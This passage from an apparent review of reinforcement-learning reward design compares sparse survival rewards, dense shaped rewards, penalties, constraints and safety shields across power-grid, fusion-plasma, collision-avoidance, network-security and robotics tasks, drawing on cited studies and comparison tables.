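| Reward | What it depends on | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
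| Survival | 1 while the grid operates, 0 after a blackout or an illegal action | 7,937 |
| Line load | The most heavily loaded line, any overloads and the number of disconnected lines | 7,485 |
| Energy loss | The share of generated power that reaches consumers | 6,705 |
| Composite | Operating cost, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the usual layout | 4,484 |

On average, the agents trained on survival fell about 11 hours short of the full four weeks, compared with two days for the line-load reward and 12 days for the composite reward. Their results varied less between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 515 steps instead of 1,323. The energy-loss runs were slow and didn't finish the planned 40 million training steps, so their results may understate how well agents can perform with that reward.

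These results agree with those from network defence, but the agents learned in an unusual way. Zetto and colleagues modelled them on the game-playing program AlphaZero, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before it chooses one. Whichever reward guided this search, the agent then chose the action that led to the longest survival in simulation, a rule that suits a survival reward. A PPO agent trained on a different reward lasted 7,403 steps, but Zetto and colleagues didn't train one on the survival reward, so it is unclear whether PPO would benefit from it too.

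The search may also explain why this reward worked even though it changes only at failure. An agent that does nothing lasts 847 steps, or about three days, so blackouts are common early in training. They become rare as the agent learns to avoid them, but an agent that searches ahead can still encounter them in simulation.

Li and colleagues' experiments on a similar 14-substation grid can't settle the question, because they compared only dense rewards. They trained each policy for only 10,240 steps, slightly more than the length of one four-week scenario. Most of the reward-design methods they tested produced no policy that completed a scenario.

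Researchers have also tried making the grid easier to run at first. According to *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021), agents trained in the standard way on a reward for spare line capacity learned very slowly, and most scenarios failed after 100 steps. The researchers therefore trained the agents in stages. As van der Sar and colleagues describe it, overloaded lines never disconnected in the first stage, and the rules then became stricter until they matched the normal simulator. The starting state stayed the same, but the agent had more time to learn from an overload before the episode ended.

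Whether a grid episode begins in the goal state depends on how the designer defines the goal. Zetto and colleagues' agent acts only when a line reaches 98% of its limit, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a similar rule. Under such a rule, the agent starts making decisions when the grid is already in danger, but it can earn the survival reward immediately because the grid is still running. If the reward required every line to be below 90% of its limit, the same agent would start outside the goal.

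The grid meets the other conditions fairly well. A blackout is easy to recognise, and a simulated one harms nobody. Researchers can run two policies through the same four weeks of recorded demand and attribute any difference to the agents' actions. The simulator also makes failures more alike than they are, since cutting off any consumer ends the episode, so losing a village counts as much as losing a city.

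Cost is the main thing the survival reward leaves out, since the reward is the same for a cheap month as for an expensive one. The official score in grid competitions, according to Li and colleagues, is 100 for the cheapest possible operation, 80 for a standard safe run, 0 for doing nothing and −100 for an immediate blackout. This omission matters little for Zetto and colleagues' agent because it can only change connections, which has no direct market cost. An agent that could also adjust how much power stations produce would need some other incentive to limit spending.

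### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. The controller has to keep the plasma in a chosen shape by adjusting the currents in the surrounding coils.

The starting state differs between experiments. In a test described in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), the learned policy took over after 0.45 seconds and had to hold a fixed plasma shape for one second, which is a stay task. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues changed the target shape at random every quarter of a second during training, so their agent repeatedly had to reach a new shape and then hold it.

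*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) gives a typical dense reward, for the DIII-D tokamak in California. It measures how far the plasma's boundary, its magnetic centre and a feature called the X-point are from their targets. Each distance d, in centimetres, earns

2 / (1 + 19^(d/8))

The value is 1 on target, 0.65 at 2 cm, 0.37 at 4 cm and 0.1 at 8 cm. The reward combines the three values so that the lowest has the most influence. With the usual formula, values of 1, 1 and 0.1 give about 0.12, whereas their average is 0.7. The agent therefore can't make up for a badly placed X-point with a perfect boundary, as it could if the terms were added. An episode ends if the plasma is more than 16 cm off target. Because every reward is positive, the agent has no incentive to fail quickly.

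A sparse version of the reward would need an error threshold, which is hard to choose well. Sorokin and colleagues' trained agent had a mean error of 2.01 cm on a fixed shape in simulation. If the threshold were 1 cm, even that agent might seldom earn a reward. If it were 5 cm, the agent could earn the full reward without improving further. Shape error is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no reward loses more information here than it does for a blackout.

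Recognising the goal is also difficult on a real machine, where the controller has to infer the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors that can fail. Sorokin and colleagues prepared their agent for sensor failures by hiding 30% of the sensors in each training episode. During training, the part of the agent that estimates returns could use the plasma's true state, but the policy had only the sensor readings. This works because the simulator used for training provides the true state, and the trained agent doesn't need the return estimates.

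Failures in a simulator are harmless, but the simulator may not match the real machine. In the 2023 study, a policy trained with reward shaping had a shape error nearly five times as large on the real tokamak as in simulation. No study appears to have compared sparse and dense rewards for plasma shape control, so the results from networks and power grids offer little guidance there.

### Aircraft and spacecraft

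Starting in the goal state helps little when an agent that does nothing would almost always stay there. This can happen in collision avoidance for aircraft or spacecraft, which resembles a stay task because the two craft begin apart and must remain apart. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 would end in a collision if neither craft changed course. An agent that does nothing earns the full "no collision" reward in 9,999 encounters and a perfect agent earns it in all 10,000, so the outcome reward barely distinguishes them.

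The designer could start every training episode on a collision course, so that doing nothing always fails. The agent would then have no practice at leaving harmless encounters alone. In normal traffic it might manoeuvre too often, which could bring an aircraft closer to a third one or use up a satellite's fuel. A reward that covers only collisions can't prevent this. Training needs a mixture of dangerous and harmless encounters and a penalty for manoeuvring.

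A near miss in which two aircraft pass 20 metres apart earns the same "no collision" reward as a pass at several kilometres, although a gust of wind could have caused a collision in the first case. Requiring a wide separation would make the reward more informative, but some encounters would then start with the aircraft already too close. The designer also has to allow for errors in the measured positions, since a recorded gap of 20 metres may have been much smaller.

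### Different tasks on the same network

The answers can also change within one domain. A defender called in after a breach faces the same machines and attacker as one that was there from the start, but it begins away from the goal. The goal may also be harder to recognise, because the attacker has had time to hide. A result from episodes that begin with a clean network is therefore weak evidence for how this defender should learn.

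An agent that tests a network for weaknesses has almost the opposite task to a defender, because it starts outside and has to find a way in. If it needs five correct actions in a row and has 20 to choose from at each step, random attempts will succeed about once in 3.2 million. A reward only for reaching the main server would therefore be much harder to find than a reward for each new machine it reaches. But success is easy to recognise, since the agent either controls the server or doesn't, and failed attempts are harmless on a test copy of the network.

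Bates and colleagues mention another difficulty for agents that look for vulnerabilities in web applications. As the agent gets better at attacking, it puts the application out of service more often, which leaves less time for further attempts. The agent therefore receives fewer rewards per hour as it improves, just as feedback becomes less frequent with improvement under a penalty for total compromise.

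### Evidence against sparse rewards

Li and colleagues' robot experiments give some of the clearest evidence against sparse rewards. Two simulated hands had to complete ten tasks, such as catching an object, stacking blocks and opening a bottle. With a reward only for success, the average success rate was 1.4%, and the best result on any task was 6%. With the best dense rewards, the average was 91.8%. The low success rate with sparse rewards is consistent with the hands seldom reaching the reward during training, since the objects start away from their targets and most of the tasks require several coordinated movements.

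The dense rewards took a lot of work to find. For each task, an AI agent wrote up to 128 reward functions, and Li and colleagues trained a separate policy on each. Each policy took about an hour to train, for a total of up to about 128 hours per task. Choosing the best of so many will also have raised the reported score somewhat, though not nearly enough to explain the gap. The search ranked the dense rewards by success rate, so this sparse measure was still useful for judging policies, even though it worked poorly as a training reward.

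An older study gives mixed evidence on safety. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) tested agents that played the video game Super Mario Bros. They first wrote a program that searched for a safe route through a level, backtracking whenever the character died, and so identified positions where a wrong move made death unavoidable. They then placed trained agents at or near these positions and counted how often they died within 40 steps. A test from the normal start can miss such weaknesses if the agent seldom reaches these positions.

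The dense reward gave up to 5 points per step for moving right and subtracted a small penalty for time and 25 points for dying. The sparse reward gave 10 points for completing each of five segments, 10 for a power-up and 1 for defeating an enemy, with the same penalty for dying. Tappler and colleagues expected agents trained with the sparse reward to be safer, because the penalty for dying was larger relative to the points they could earn. But after 20,000 episodes, the sparse agents died more often in every comparison except one.

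The researchers suggest that the sparse agents may have learned the game less well, and performance tests support this. The training settings may be part of the reason. Both groups used a discount factor of 0.9, so a 10-point bonus 50 steps away was worth only 0.05 points. The dense reward for moving right was immediate, so it wasn't discounted. The study therefore shows that a larger relative penalty for failure doesn't make an agent safe if the agent can't learn the task, but it isn't strong evidence about well-trained agents.

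### A sparse goal with safety penalties

Some control researchers use a sparse reward for the goal and add separate terms for safety. In *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework*, Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated 100-kilogram rover that steers with all four wheels. The rover can't turn on the spot, so it often has to move away from a target before reaching it. The researchers avoided a distance reward because it would penalise these detours.

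The rover received −1 per step until it came within 15 cm of the target, when it received +1. It also received −10 for being within 5 cm of an obstacle and −100 for leaving the area. Hindsight relabelling made the sparse target reward learnable. The rover reached 97% of its targets, compared with 29% for an earlier method. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the reward.

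The size of each penalty determines what the rover may trade for safety. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point at every step forever adds up to −100, so leaving the area is no better than never arriving. The penalty for approaching the obstacle is much weaker. The rover loses nine more points for a step near the obstacle than for an ordinary step, so a shortcut past it is worthwhile if it saves more than about nine steps, which take less than a quarter of a second at 40 steps per second.

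### How a separate constraint differs

A penalty sets a price for failure, and the failure rate depends on what the agent gains by taking risks. A separate constraint instead limits the failure rate directly. Suppose a robot can take a short route that uses 10 units of energy and fails 5% of the time, or a long one that uses 16 units and fails 1% of the time. With a penalty of 200 for failure, the expected costs are

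short route: 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20

long route: 16 + 0.01 × 200 = 18

The robot takes the long route. If the price of energy doubles, the riskier route costs 30 and the long route costs 34, so the robot switches to the riskier one. With a constraint that at most 1% of trips may fail, it would take the long route at either price.

During training, the constraint often still works through a number inside the reward, but the algorithm adjusts that number instead of leaving it to the designer. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, gave their agent a reward of λ if it reached its target safely and nothing otherwise, minus the cost of moving. They then updated λ by the rule

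new λ = old λ − η × (success rate − required rate)

where η is a small step size. If the agent succeeds too rarely, success becomes more valuable; if it succeeds more often than required, λ falls and cost matters more.

A constraint can still produce strange behaviour. Schmid and colleagues required a simulated vehicle to reach its target safely on at least 60% of trips, at the lowest average cost. The standard method met this requirement by "giving up" on some trips and staying near the start, which used hardly any energy. In a course with scattered obstacles, failed trips had an average cost of 0.73, compared with 9.21 for successful ones.

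Schmid and colleagues therefore changed the objective to minimise the cost of successful trips only, arguing that the battery use of a crashed drone is irrelevant. The cost of successful trips fell to 7.04, because the vehicle took shorter routes close to obstacles. But their definition of failure covers both hitting an obstacle and not arriving, and the new policy's failures came from risky manoeuvres instead of from standing still. For a delivery robot, a parcel that never leaves is much better than a collision. A single constraint, like a yes-or-no reward, counts both failures the same, a weakness that separate limits on collisions and missed deliveries would avoid.

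The λ reward is sparse because the agent receives it only at the end of a successful trip, so Schmid and colleagues trained in three stages. They first set λ high and started the vehicle at random positions across the whole area. Next, they trained it from its real starting position. Finally, they adjusted λ to reach the required success rate. The agent learned all four courses, but in three of them its successful trips had higher costs than those planned by a method that calculated the best actions on a grid. The agent never used a narrow shortcut that the other method found. The researchers suggest that starting with the safest possible policy may have left it too cautious. They didn't train an agent without the stages or with a dense reward, so it isn't clear how much the stages helped.

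A third way to handle safety is a shield, a program that checks actions while the agent is running and can block dangerous ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a shield in simulated power grids. A shield can stop a dangerous action even if the reward encouraged it, but Tappler and colleagues note that shielding methods typically need a complete and accurate model of the environment. Such a model is easier to build for the physics of a power line than for the behavior of an attacker.

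### The conditions compared

The table applies the five questions to typical versions of each task. The answers are judgements, and a different goal or simulator could change them.

| Task | Begins in or near the goal? | Goal easy to recognise? | Harmless failure in training? | Outcome due to the agent? | Failures equally bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a clean network | Yes | In a simulator; harder in a real network | In a simulator | Mostly | No; some machines matter more |
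| Defending after a breach | No | Harder, as the attacker may be hidden | In a simulator | Partly; some damage came earlier | No |
| Testing a network for weaknesses | No | Yes | On a test copy | Mostly | Mostly |
| Running a power grid | Yes, if the goal is to avoid a blackout | Yes | In a simulator | Mostly | In the simulator, apart from timing |
| Holding a plasma shape | Usually | Only through sensors | In a simulator | Mostly | No; errors vary in size |
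| Following changing plasma shapes | No, after each change | Only through sensors | In a simulator | Mostly | No; errors vary in size |
| Avoiding collisions in air or space | Yes, but often without any action | Mostly; near misses are unclear | In a simulator | Often not; most encounters are harmless | No |
| Driving to a destination | No | Yes | In a simulator | Partly; other drivers matter | No |
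| Treating patients from old records | No | Survival is; good health is harder | No; the agent can't try treatments | Partly; illness matters greatly | No |
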